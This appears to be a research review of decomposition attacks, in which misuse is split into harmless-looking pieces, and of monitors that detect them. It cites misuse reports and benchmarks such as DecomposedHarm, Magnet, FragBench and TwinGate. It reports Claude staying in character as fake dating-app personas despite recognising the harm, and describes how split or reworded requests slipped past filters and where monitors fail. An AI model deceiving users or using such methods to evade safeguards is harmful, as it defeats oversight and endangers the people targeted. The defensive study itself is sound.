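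Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused before the operators told their story, or how it responded to the same tasks without the story, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of splitting the tasks. The campaign does show that attackers can build a harmful result by applying a structure to pieces. It is weaker evidence that a useful policy has to permit those pieces, since Claude seems to have allowed many of them only because the operators lied about who they were. Checking users' identities might have stopped this attack.

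### Refused whole, answered in parts

A case from 2026 is better evidence of task splitting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who used free accounts spread over 16 registered organisations to build malicious software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran.

Claude refused nine out of ten of the attacker's openly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent when the attacker broke projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Of the companies' reports, Anthropic's comes closest to comparing whole and split requests from the same attacker, but it gives no refusal rate for the pieces, so the size of the difference is unknown.

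The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. After ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests, they asked for "building-block code", which OpenAI thinks they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI considers these pieces harmless unless someone misuses them. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, so the developer already knew much about how the pieces fit together.

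A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them separate roles, such as writing code, doing research and reviewing the code. The group hid what the software was for and divided the work so that their full intent wasn't clear from any single session. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic says the users in this and its other weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how it worked.

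These users all belong to the narrow group described in the expertise objection, people who know enough to ask for the pieces but still benefit from the answers. Attackers without that knowledge may instead be using orchestration software, which divides up an attack for them. Anthropic found that the method from the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download such software. The software may split tasks only to organise the work, even if this also hides the attack's purpose from a filter.

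Splitting a task is one of several ways to get around a refusal. When Claude refused some requests from a commercial election-manipulation business in Malaysia, the operator negotiated milder wording.

### Pieces that are ordinary office work

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses through intermediaries in other countries, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager used it for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic says that each request seemed "individually mundane". This case is the strongest support for the premise that a useful model must permit the pieces, because a model that refused to draft price enquiries would be of little use to a business.

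Yet the same user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. A filter could have caught that request without access to the others. Anthropic also does not say that the manager deliberately split up a forbidden request, and buying equipment already involves a series of small office tasks.

Fraudulent job applications raise the same difficulty, because a covering letter for an invented applicant reads like any other. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists "deceptive employment schemes" among its cases, and the Russian-speaking developer in the October edition also asked for help automating job applications.

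In the largest case of this kind, a Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users who had been promised conversations with real people. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

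The harm in this case depended on facts outside the text, as it does with a phishing email. Nobody combined the answers into a prohibited output, so it was not a decomposition attack. It still shows how much harm a filter can miss when it checks one exchange at a time.

### Different accounts and different companies

Apart from campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through thousands of fake accounts, the clearest example of splitting tasks across accounts comes from OpenAI. It banned a cluster of accounts whose Korean-speaking users were working on malicious software and the systems that control it. Many of the accounts were active at the same times, but each was used for one narrow task, such as adapting a browser extension or configuring a private network. A reviewer who saw only one account's history could have mistaken its user for an ordinary developer.

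An ordinary team whose members each had an account and a speciality would leave the same kind of record. OpenAI doesn't say that these users divided the work to hide it, and it found no evidence that its models wrote the malicious programs used in a related campaign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different companies' models at different points in an operation. A Russian propaganda operation, for example, broke video scripts into two-sentence snippets and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator.

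In one biology case, a developer divided the work more deliberately. The developer ran an AI platform for life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some of the scientists worked on making a virus more transmissible, which can help in designing vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. The developer programmed the platform to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and a test of the software failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

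This resembles the attack Jones and colleagues tested, in which the guarded model did the permitted work and another model did the rest. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and its classifier blocked the original request for help with a grant application. The case shows that some users already divide work between models based on what each one refuses.

Organisations also split work among people who don't know its purpose. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a covert Russian operation hired researchers in Latin America for a front organisation. OpenAI believes they did the work in good faith. Those researchers could remember last week's tasks and ask their managers questions, while a model in a new session usually has only the current request. If the researchers were deceived anyway, better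 judgement might not be enough to protect a model.

### What the models added

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, fatally shooting himself just before the explosion. According to the police in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone anonymously. Michigan Public (2025) also lists questions about ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

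Some of these questions are harmless alone, but one about the quantity of explosives needed is suspicious on its own. Nothing in the police account suggests that Livelsberger split up a request to avoid a refusal. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the questions over about an hour. If they were all in one session, a safeguard that checked the whole conversation would have covered all of them.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT helped much. OpenAI said the answers were already public on the internet and came with warnings. Investigators had not yet established what set off the explosion, though it may have been the flash from Livelsberger's gun. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), experts disagreed over how much ChatGPT's role should worry people. The case is weak evidence that attackers need a guarded model to get the pieces, since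 a search engine might have worked just as well.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its hacking cases from 2025. ChatGPT had made the attackers' work faster and their messages better written, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had given them abilities they couldn't have obtained from public sources. Anthropic reports much larger gains, but it measures the speed, scale and depth of an operation rather than new abilities. Its measure would count a model that does a month of routine work in a day as a large gain, even if the attackers could have done the same work without it.

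Neither company measured uplift as Brown and colleagues define it, by subtracting what the attacker could do with an unguarded model. Some attackers seem to have had alternatives. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude, and a Chinese user developing software to plan attacks on air defences ran a private model alongside Claude.

On the other hand, attackers work hard to keep their access. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, the platform's operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. People seldom do that for a model that is no better than a free one, although the paid model might be better only at the harmless parts of their work.

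During the espionage campaign, Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its findings. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

### How the connections came to light

The table shows how the companies or the police say they found these cases or identified who was behind them. The second-to-last row covers Chinese-speaking users who wrote fraudulent emails with ChatGPT's help.

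| Case | What exposed or identified the users |
|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Sustained activity triggered detection, and a ten-day investigation traced its extent |
| Yemeni weapons group | An internal investigation into suspected weapons development |
| Russian procurement | Breaches of Anthropic's rules on use and location |
| Russian-speaking developer | Posts in a Telegram channel for criminal groups |
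| Chinese-speaking email writers | At least one address used both to register an account and, reportedly, to send the emails |
| Las Vegas | A police investigation after the explosion |

None of these accounts clearly describes an automatic monitor piecing together a prohibited task from harmless-looking parts. The espionage campaign comes nearest, but its volume may have given it away, since Claude was carrying out several operations a second at the campaign's peak. Several of the other clues, such as a user's location or email address, came from outside the requests themselves. An attacker who sent a few questions a day and kept these details separate would leave much less to find.

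The companies rarely say which cases they detected automatically. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says it detected them through a combination of automated safeguards and human investigators. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges, because many requests could be innocent or abusive depending on context.

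### What the reports leave out

All these cases involve attackers who were caught, which skews the evidence on splitting more than on most methods. An attacker who splits a task perfectly sends only ordinary questions, so the company has little reason to investigate. The Iranian attacker also made openly malicious requests, and the Russian buyer wrote incriminating briefings. Undetected attackers may be more careful, but the reports can't show how many of them there are.

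The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic bans millions of accounts, but its September report describes only a few dozen operations, which Anthropic says "aren't typical misuse". When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check the underlying conversations. A company may have reasons to stress how capable its model is, how well its safeguards work or how little harm it caused.

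A provider usually cannot see what happens to its model's answers once the user has copied them elsewhere. OpenAI had no access to the finished software, so it says only that the Russian-speaking developer "likely" assembled the pieces. Without the software, nobody can tell which answers the attacker used, which ones were wrong, or whether the attacker replaced them with code from a public website.

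Nobody has observed the same attacker working without the model. Researchers can't randomly assign real spies to work without Claude, but companies could learn more from their existing records. For banned accounts, they could publish how often the model refused the direct requests and how often it refused the smaller tasks that followed, then test whether an open model from the same month could have done those tasks.

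## Monitors that read a whole conversation

An attack is easiest to detect when the user asks for every piece in one conversation, because a single monitor can then read all the evidence. Several teams have tested how well and how early such monitors detect these attacks.

### How a sequential monitor works

A sequential monitor is usually a second language model that runs alongside the chatbot. Each time a message arrives, a program gives the monitor the whole conversation so far and asks what goal the messages serve together. The monitor returns a score, and the program blocks the conversation if the score reaches a threshold.

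Suppose the speculator asks the factory's chatbot all three questions in one conversation, and the operator has set the threshold at 7 out of 10. The question about electricity is ordinary, so the monitor returns 1. After the question about ports it returns 3, since a supplier might ask both. When the question about welders arrives, the monitor's input still includes the other two. If its instructions list what each town lacks, it can work out that the three answers leave only Dunley. It then returns 8, and the program withholds the third answer. The speculator still has the first two answers, which leave two possible towns.

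A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message is simple, but it processes far more text. In a conversation of 30 messages of 100 words each, it processes 46,500 words, compared with 3,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. Even without the rereading, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that checking all traffic with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. A sequential monitor is therefore practical only if a small model can do the job.

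### Small monitors and split tasks

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model can detect decomposition attacks by monitoring the whole conversation. The team built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks, some harmful and some harmless for comparison, including jobs for agents, image requests and questions. Each task also has a version split into harmless-looking pieces. The split attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

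The monitor reads the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. With a carefully written prompt, a lightweight monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety filter from Meta, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

An attacker can try to hide the pieces among unrelated harmless tasks. Chen Yueh-Han's team added many random tasks, ran an automated search for ways around the monitors, and reports that the monitors remained robust. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran a gentler version of the test on some of the same tasks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They put a harmless request into about half the gaps between the harmful ones, which lengthened the average conversation from 30 messages to 42. The share of attacks their monitors caught fell by one to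 five percentage points.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) supports the case for judging requests together. It tested image generators with series of two to five requests that look ordinary one at a time but tell a hateful story in order. A 1936 Nazi children's book made an antisemitic claim the same way, through two pictures of everyday scenes. Five leading image generators completed at least 94% of the series.

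Leng and colleagues then added a monitor that reread all the requests before each new picture. It stopped 107 of 110 hateful stories before they were complete and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones, which the team had made by changing a few details of the hateful stories. When the same monitoring model received only finished pictures, it caught at most 67.5% of the hateful sets, and Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4%. The two tests used different material, but the large gap suggests that the user's requests reveal the story more clearly than the pictures do.

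Attackers who know how a monitor works don't necessarily get past it. When Brown and colleagues gave six testers full access to their monitor for hacking tasks, it caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split the task within one conversation. That monitor also used evidence from other sessions, but the team's ordinary monitor, which read one context at a time, had caught nearly all such attacks too.

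Chen Yueh-Han's team calls guarding against split tasks "surprisingly easy" with monitors that read the whole conversation. The team's scoring makes this easier in one respect, because a flag counts as a success if it comes at or before the piece that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor therefore gets full credit for flagging an attacker's first request, however little evidence there is by then.

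### Early, timely and late flags

Pramod and colleagues propose a stricter test. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts. Some contain split tasks, some contain harmless tasks for comparison, and others contain prompt injections, which are instructions in a web page, email or other outside text that the agent mistakes for its user's. They then ran 17 monitor set-ups on the transcripts and recorded where each one first raised a flag.

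The interval metric is the share of harmful conversations in which the monitor's first flag falls inside the harm window. This window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful, and closes when the agent carries out the action that achieves the attacker's overall goal.

Suppose that the contractor who used an office agent to narrow down the factory's location now does everything in one conversation, and that the company forbids the agent to name the site or to shorten the list of towns for outsiders.

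| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor asks for a spreadsheet of the four towns | Early |
| 2 | The agent creates it | Early |
| 3 | The contractor asks the agent to delete towns without enough power for the factory | Early |
| 4 | The agent says it will delete Arden | Timely, as the window opens |
| 5 | The agent deletes Arden | Timely |
| 6 | The contractor asks it to delete inland towns | Timely |
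| 7 | The agent says it will delete Belmere | Timely |
| 8 | The agent deletes Belmere | Timely |
| 9 | The contractor asks it to delete towns with too few welders and email the list | Timely |
| 10 | The agent says it will delete Corran and send the list | Timely |
| 11 | The agent issues the commands that do so | Timely, as the window closes |
| 12 | The agent reports that it has finished | Late |

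A flag at message 1 would stop a contractor who has asked only for a table of public facts. A flag at message 4 would prevent even the first deletion, and one at message 11 could still stop the email. By message 12 the contractor has the name of the town, and that disclosure can't be undone.

### Why a high AUC can hide poor timing

Suppose three monitors each flag this conversation once, the first at message 1, the second at message 9 and the third at message 12. AUC depends only on the highest score each conversation reaches, wherever it occurs, so the monitors have the same AUC if they give each conversation the same highest score. The interval metric credits only the monitor that flagged message 9.

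The table shows how five of the set-ups performed on split tasks, with Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | The joint purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
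| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotes picked from the whole conversation | How suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User messages and tool results (a DecomposedHarm prompt) | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole conversation raised the share of attacks flagged from 78% to about 95%. The monitors that read more than the current message separated harmful conversations from harmless ones almost equally well, but the share of their first flags that fell inside the window ranged from 14% to 50%.

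Even these shares are inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each measure after seeing the results. When they instead set the threshold beforehand on a separate set of harmless conversations, the monitor that worked from quotes first flagged 37.8% of attacks inside the window, 52.0% too early and 1.9% too late, and missed 8.3%. The monitor that judged the joint purpose of the tasks flagged 88.8% too early.

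Some of these flags count as early because the benchmark's window can open only on a message from the agent. A monitor that scores every message often flags the user's request just before that, as at message 3 in the factory example. Stopping there would be sensible, since the contractor has just asked for something forbidden. When the team counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the joint-purpose monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

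The team examined 21 of the other early flags, from three monitors, and judged that 18 fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive email that the agent had not yet sent. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one was a plain mistake. If the attacker is the user, a provider may want to stop the work at the drafting stage. The low interval figures are therefore weak evidence that these monitors would fail to prevent harm, but they do show that a good AUC does not indicate when a monitor will intervene.

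### Refusals, false alarms and injections

A monitor that judges the joint purpose of the tasks can also flag conversations in which the agent has already refused. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to a chosen point and then had the agent refuse. When the agent refused in place of the first harmful act, the joint-purpose monitor flagged 95.6% of the conversations, and the monitor that judged the latest action flagged 46.9%. The joint-purpose monitor gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10. An agent that refuses because a request looks like fraud states that suspicion in the conversation, and the monitor treats the statement as further evidence about the tasks.

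These flags are not plainly wrong, since a provider may still want to know that somebody tried. But they take up reviewers' time with conversations in which the agent needed no help.

The 10% limit on false alarms is also very loose compared with Anthropic's newest classifiers, which flag 0.05% of real traffic. When Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of their three main monitors and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave the highest possible score to too many harmless conversations. Leng and colleagues did better, with 2 false alarms in 110 conversations, but that sample is too small to show how a monitor would behave at the rates that real traffic requires.

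The attacks a monitor can catch also depend on what it judges. On prompt injections, the joint-purpose monitor had an AUC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985. Every test conversation contained the malicious instruction, and in the harmless ones the agent ignored it, so only the agent's behaviour distinguished them from the harmful ones. On split tasks, judging the latest action instead of the joint purpose lowered AUC by less than 0.01.

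### How innocent the pieces were

These tests may also make split tasks look easier to detect than they would be in practice. A monitor that read only the agent's current message scored an AUC of 0.904. If each step had looked innocent on its own, it should have scored little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of the steps must have looked suspicious without any history, unlike the speculator's question about welders.

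How Pramod and colleagues made the transcripts may have contributed to this. Gemma wrote all the agent's replies and invented its tool results with access to the attacker's goal, and it sometimes started on the harmful goal before the user had asked for it. When the team rewrote 50 conversations without giving Gemma the goal, the joint-purpose monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so access to the goal probably wasn't the main reason.

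The monitor's size mattered less. A Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 when it judged the joint purpose of the tasks, which supports Chen Yueh-Han's team's finding that an inexpensive monitor can be enough. Long written reasoning raised AUC by at most 0.036 on Gemma while using 49 to 80 times as many output tokens, and it made results slightly worse on a larger Qwen model.

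### Longer conversations

The agent conversations in these tests averaged about 30 to 40 messages, and a real coding session can be far longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 set-ups of guard models such as Llama Guard. As the text grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful passages they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Llama Guard 4's share fell from 55.5% to 7.3%.

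Most of the decline came from dilution, as the harmful passage became a smaller share of the text. Length also contributed, since detection still fell by about 18 points when the team filled the extra space with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless text.

These passages were openly harmful, so the study didn't test split tasks. Dilution could be worse for a split task because no single passage stands out. Checking the text in shorter chunks, one of the team's remedies, improved the average result of six guard models by 22%. But chunking could separate the question about ports from the question about welders, and the monitor would again judge each one alone.

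Kramár and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes, which are small classifiers that reuse the calculations a chatbot makes while processing a request. Probes need very little computing power, but those trained on short requests did badly on long ones. A new design solved much of this by relying on the most suspicious points in the text instead of averaging all of it. That should work well for a harmful paragraph buried in a long document, but it is less clear that it would help with three questions that each look harmless.

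Of the team's accurate arrangements, the one that used the least compute ran a probe on every request and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The language model handled fewer than 10% of requests, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. These tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues say that conversations with several turns remain partly unsolved.

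All the monitors in this section need the pieces to be in the conversation they read. But the agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested often completed split tasks with no shared history. If a user opens a new chat for each piece, a sequential monitor can therefore get only one harmless request at a time, unless the provider also keeps evidence across sessions.

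## Monitors that connect sessions and accounts

A user can evade a monitor that reads one conversation at a time by opening a new chat for each piece, but the provider still has the text. A monitor that reads an account's whole history could connect the speculator's three answers if it could pick them out from the rest of that history. If the speculator uses three accounts, the monitor has to find the answers in the histories of all users.

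### One user's most suspicious prompts

To test the one-account case, Brown and colleagues ran jailbreaks and decomposition attacks on the questions they had written to measure uplift, and labelled the resulting prompts harmful. They ran the same attacks on WMDP questions, which guarded models do not refuse, and labelled those prompts harmless.

Judging one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 when the prompts were jailbreaks and 0.60 when they were pieces of a decomposed request, where guessing would score 0.50. Further training on a fifth of the prompts raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so the pieces remained harder to classify even after the filter had been trained on the same attack.

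The team then had monitors judge users instead of individual prompts. The simplest monitor reads a window of the user's latest prompts (fewer than 100). It worked well when about half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful, but an attacker can ask enough harmless questions in between to push earlier pieces of the attack out of the window.

A buffer defence avoids this by keeping the prompts from each user that the filter rated most harmful, up to 30 of them, however old they are. When the user sends a new prompt, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system denies that user's later requests.

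With the buffer, the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while that of the retrained Llama Guard rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Brown and colleagues think stronger models gain more because they reason better over several prompts at once. Harmless filler still increased false alarms for every monitor they tried.

The buffer also works only if the filter gives each piece a slightly raised score. The speculator's question about welders is no more suspicious than a question about the canteen. If the speculator asks 200 such questions, the 30 prompts in the buffer may include none of the three that matter.

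The test used artificial users, each with a history of 10 to 400 randomly drawn prompts. The honest users' prompts were all pieces of WMDP questions, so the results don't show how the monitor would treat people who mostly ask for recipes or help with homework.

### What a user has collected

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that a monitor shouldn't select messages to keep based on how suspicious they look. A harmless answer may become part of something dangerous only when the user obtains the rest, perhaps weeks later, and by then the monitor may have discarded it.

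They also want monitors to track intent and capability separately. Intent is what the user's requests suggest about their purpose, which the user can disguise, for example by mentioning a school project. Capability is what the model's answers and tools have given the user, and a cover story doesn't change it. Magnet, the detector they built and tested, tracks only capability.

Experts first write a checklist of components for each kind of attack. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, without the user's requests, and marks each component 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if it didn't. The user's inventory V combines the marks from all n sessions:

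V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component counts as collected if any session supplied it. The factory's checklist might consist of power, port and welders. The speculator's three sessions would then score (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), giving a combined inventory of (1, 1, 1). The operator chooses what fraction of a checklist triggers a flag. With a threshold of two-thirds, Magnet would flag the speculator after the second session, when two towns were still possible.

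To get attacks for the test, Isak and Dressman had nine models attempt two tasks, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the components on a scoring list. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each piece had its own session. Splitting made little difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

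They then compared three detectors on 336 cases, using real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks as the harmless cases. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were attacks. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high.

| Detector | What it reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
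| Compression | The 20 messages most like a known attack component | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | The assistant's outputs in every session, as a checklist | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from the other two figures. Most of the improvement came simply from using several sessions. Magnet's recall was three points higher than compression's, which would be about five more attacks caught if half the cases were attacks.

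The compression detector keeps a fixed number of messages, so copies of a single session could fill all 20 places. The buffer probably has the same weakness. Isak and Dressman flooded histories with copies of one malicious session. With 25 times as many messages from that session, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results at the multiples in between were erratic, and compression did better than Magnet at 15 times. In theory, copies should have no effect on Magnet, since a component already marked 1 stays at 1. The variation probably comes from the language model that marks the checklists.

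An inventory that never shrinks is a problem for honest users with long histories. The student of industrial geography would also reach (1, 1, 1) by the end of the year, and Magnet is designed not to consider the student's reasons. Isak and Dressman tested long histories by adding harmless sessions to attacks, so their results don't show how often honest users would complete a checklist by accident.

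Magnet can also detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into components. For example, it would miss a speculator who asked about flood defences instead of ports, unless the checklist included flood defences too.

### Sessions that share files

Agents have to store their results somewhere, which leaves another link between sessions. The contractor who narrowed down the factory's location over four sessions used the same spreadsheet each time. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses links of this kind.

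The researchers started from public reports on 24 cyber campaigns. In 13 of these, investigators had directly observed the attackers using a language model, and in the other 11 the evidence was weaker or absent. For each campaign, they wrote a prompt describing as much of the attack as a single agent could carry out. Claude Opus split each prompt into 4 to 16 pieces. The researchers then varied details such as file names to make 100 versions of each campaign, for a total of 25,400 pieces.

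An automated system reworded the pieces that a safety judge refused, raising the judge's acceptance rate from about 60% to nearly 100% within ten rounds. Agents ran the accepted pieces in a sandbox to check that together they still achieved the campaign's goal. A judge that reads one piece at a time catches almost nothing in this collection, but only because the team selected pieces that got past such a judge.

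The detector treats each tool call an agent makes as a point on a graph. It connects two points if they come from the same session, mention the same file or web address, or contain nearly identical commands. A classifier then estimates the chance that each point belongs to an attack, using information such as the tool called, the amount of data that passed through it and the tools called at neighbouring points. Across the seven classifiers tested, overall F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

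These scores probably overstate how well the detector would do on real traffic. The attack records came from agents that ran the pieces, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the harmless records, so a classifier could score well by telling real records from invented ones. Mehta and colleagues matched several features of the two sets, such as file length, and acknowledge that other differences may remain. The classifiers had also trained on other versions of the same 24 campaigns, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a new one.

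The best classifier's F1 score ranged from 0.81 on the easiest campaigns to 0.06 on the hardest, which had only 16 pieces. Its accuracy, the share of all events it labelled correctly, was about 95% on both. Nearly all the events in the hardest campaign's test were harmless, so 95% accuracy means the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless event in twenty. Because there were so few attack events to find, almost everything it flagged was a false alarm.

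### Matching purpose instead of wording

All these detectors link requests through a user, a session or a shared file. An attacker with several accounts can remove most of these links, so the provider then has to search everyone's requests for the ones that belong together.

The usual tool for finding related text is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are poor at finding the pieces of one task. The speculator's question about electricity is closest to someone else's question about electricity and far from the speculator's own question about welders. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, three questions that serve one purpose but share almost no vocabulary.

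Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to match requests by purpose. The model was trained on pairs of pieces from the same task, and it learned to give them similar lists of numbers and to give dissimilar lists to pieces from different tasks. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the closest past requests and passes them to a guard model along with the new one. The guard model then judges what task the requests would serve together.

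In tests on split tasks from DecomposedHarm, the trained model's ten closest matches included on average 76.6% of the other pieces of the same task, compared with 71.9% for a general embedding model more than 25 times its size. When another model had paraphrased the pieces, the figures fell to 64.9% and 58.8%.

A Qwen3 guard model with 8 billion parameters recognised 52.1% of harmful requests when given one retrieved request as context, and 74.1% when given five. With five, its precision was 91.3%, which would correspond to a false-positive rate of about 7% if the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A larger Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, produced fewer false positives but recognised only 58.5% of the harmful requests.

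Another test hid the pieces among 50,000 real messages to ChatGPT. The closest match to a piece was another piece of the same task 95.7% of the time, so even this many unrelated messages were not much of an obstacle. The figure fell to 77.2% when the team added five similarly worded requests from other tasks for each piece. When the team also added 24 competing tasks, the five embedding models compared found the right match for only 51% to 62% of the harmful pieces, against 88% to 96% of the harmless ones.

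The realistic difficulty is that the requests most similar to the speculator's come from hauliers, welders and electricians, the people the chatbot is supposed to serve.

### Blocking without knowing who is asking

Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate for a provider with no usable information about who sends each request. TwinGate receives everyone's requests in one long stream and has to decide on each as it arrives, with only the text of earlier requests as context.

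TwinGate computes two embeddings of each request, one from an ordinary embedding model that represents the request's literal meaning and one from a model trained to group requests by harmful goal.

1. It searches past requests for one with almost the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, it searches for a past request with a similar harmful goal. If the closest match is above a threshold, it blocks the new request.

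The repeated decisions protect honest users. Thousands of people may ask the same ordinary question, and their requests could otherwise form a tight group that looks like a coordinated attack.

Training pulls pieces of the same harmful goal toward one another and toward the full statement of that goal. Harmless requests only push the harmful groups away. When the team also pulled harmless requests into groups, performance collapsed.

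Sun and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests that they had constructed or collected. These included pieces of 8,681 harmful goals, pieces of about 250,000 harmless goals, and about 604,000 unrelated harmless questions. The same models split both kinds of goal, which reduces the chance that TwinGate merely learned to recognise a splitting model's style. The harmful goals in the test set did not appear in training.

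TwinGate blocked at least one piece of about 77% of the harmful goals, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a sliding window of recent requests had a false-positive rate above 10%. TwinGate can't block the first piece because it has nothing to match it with. The first block came on average at request 2.65, so an attacker typically got one or two answers before being refused. Requiring two similar past requests instead of one should reduce the risk of coincidental blocks, but it lowered recall to 73% and delayed the average first block to request 3.40.

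The team also attacked the system with an automated tool that keeps trying new ways to split a goal. The tool succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Paraphrasing every piece raised its success rate against TwinGate to 16%, and an attack that used the exact numbers inside TwinGate's model reached 18%. More attempts didn't help, because TwinGate stored each failed attempt and compared later ones with it.

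This is good evidence that the defense works against the attacks the team tried. But a system that doesn't identify its users can't ban them, so an attacker who keeps experimenting loses only time.

TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four processors, far more than guard models that process text with a full language model. But it also has to store past requests, and one processor's memory could hold only about six million, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. To save space, Sun and colleagues merge similar old requests and drop the ones that have gone longest without a match. To test this, they spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as the setup allowed. Detection held up when the store had room for a quarter of the traffic, weakened at 15% and deteriorated badly at 10%.

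### Comparing accounts as requests arrive

TwinGate automatically blocks a request if it resembles an earlier one closely enough. Brown and colleagues, who built the distributed hacking attack, designed a monitor that has a language model read the related conversations before it blocks a request for such a resemblance. Reading them for every request would be too slow and expensive, so the monitor chooses which requests to examine.

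Suppose that a worker agent on one account sends a request as part of the attack. The monitor takes four steps:

- **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads that conversation alone and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
- **Embed.** An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers.
- **Assign.** The system compares the list with the average of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations from any account. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations.
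- **Escalate.** A language model reads the current request together with the most suspicious conversations in its cluster, and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

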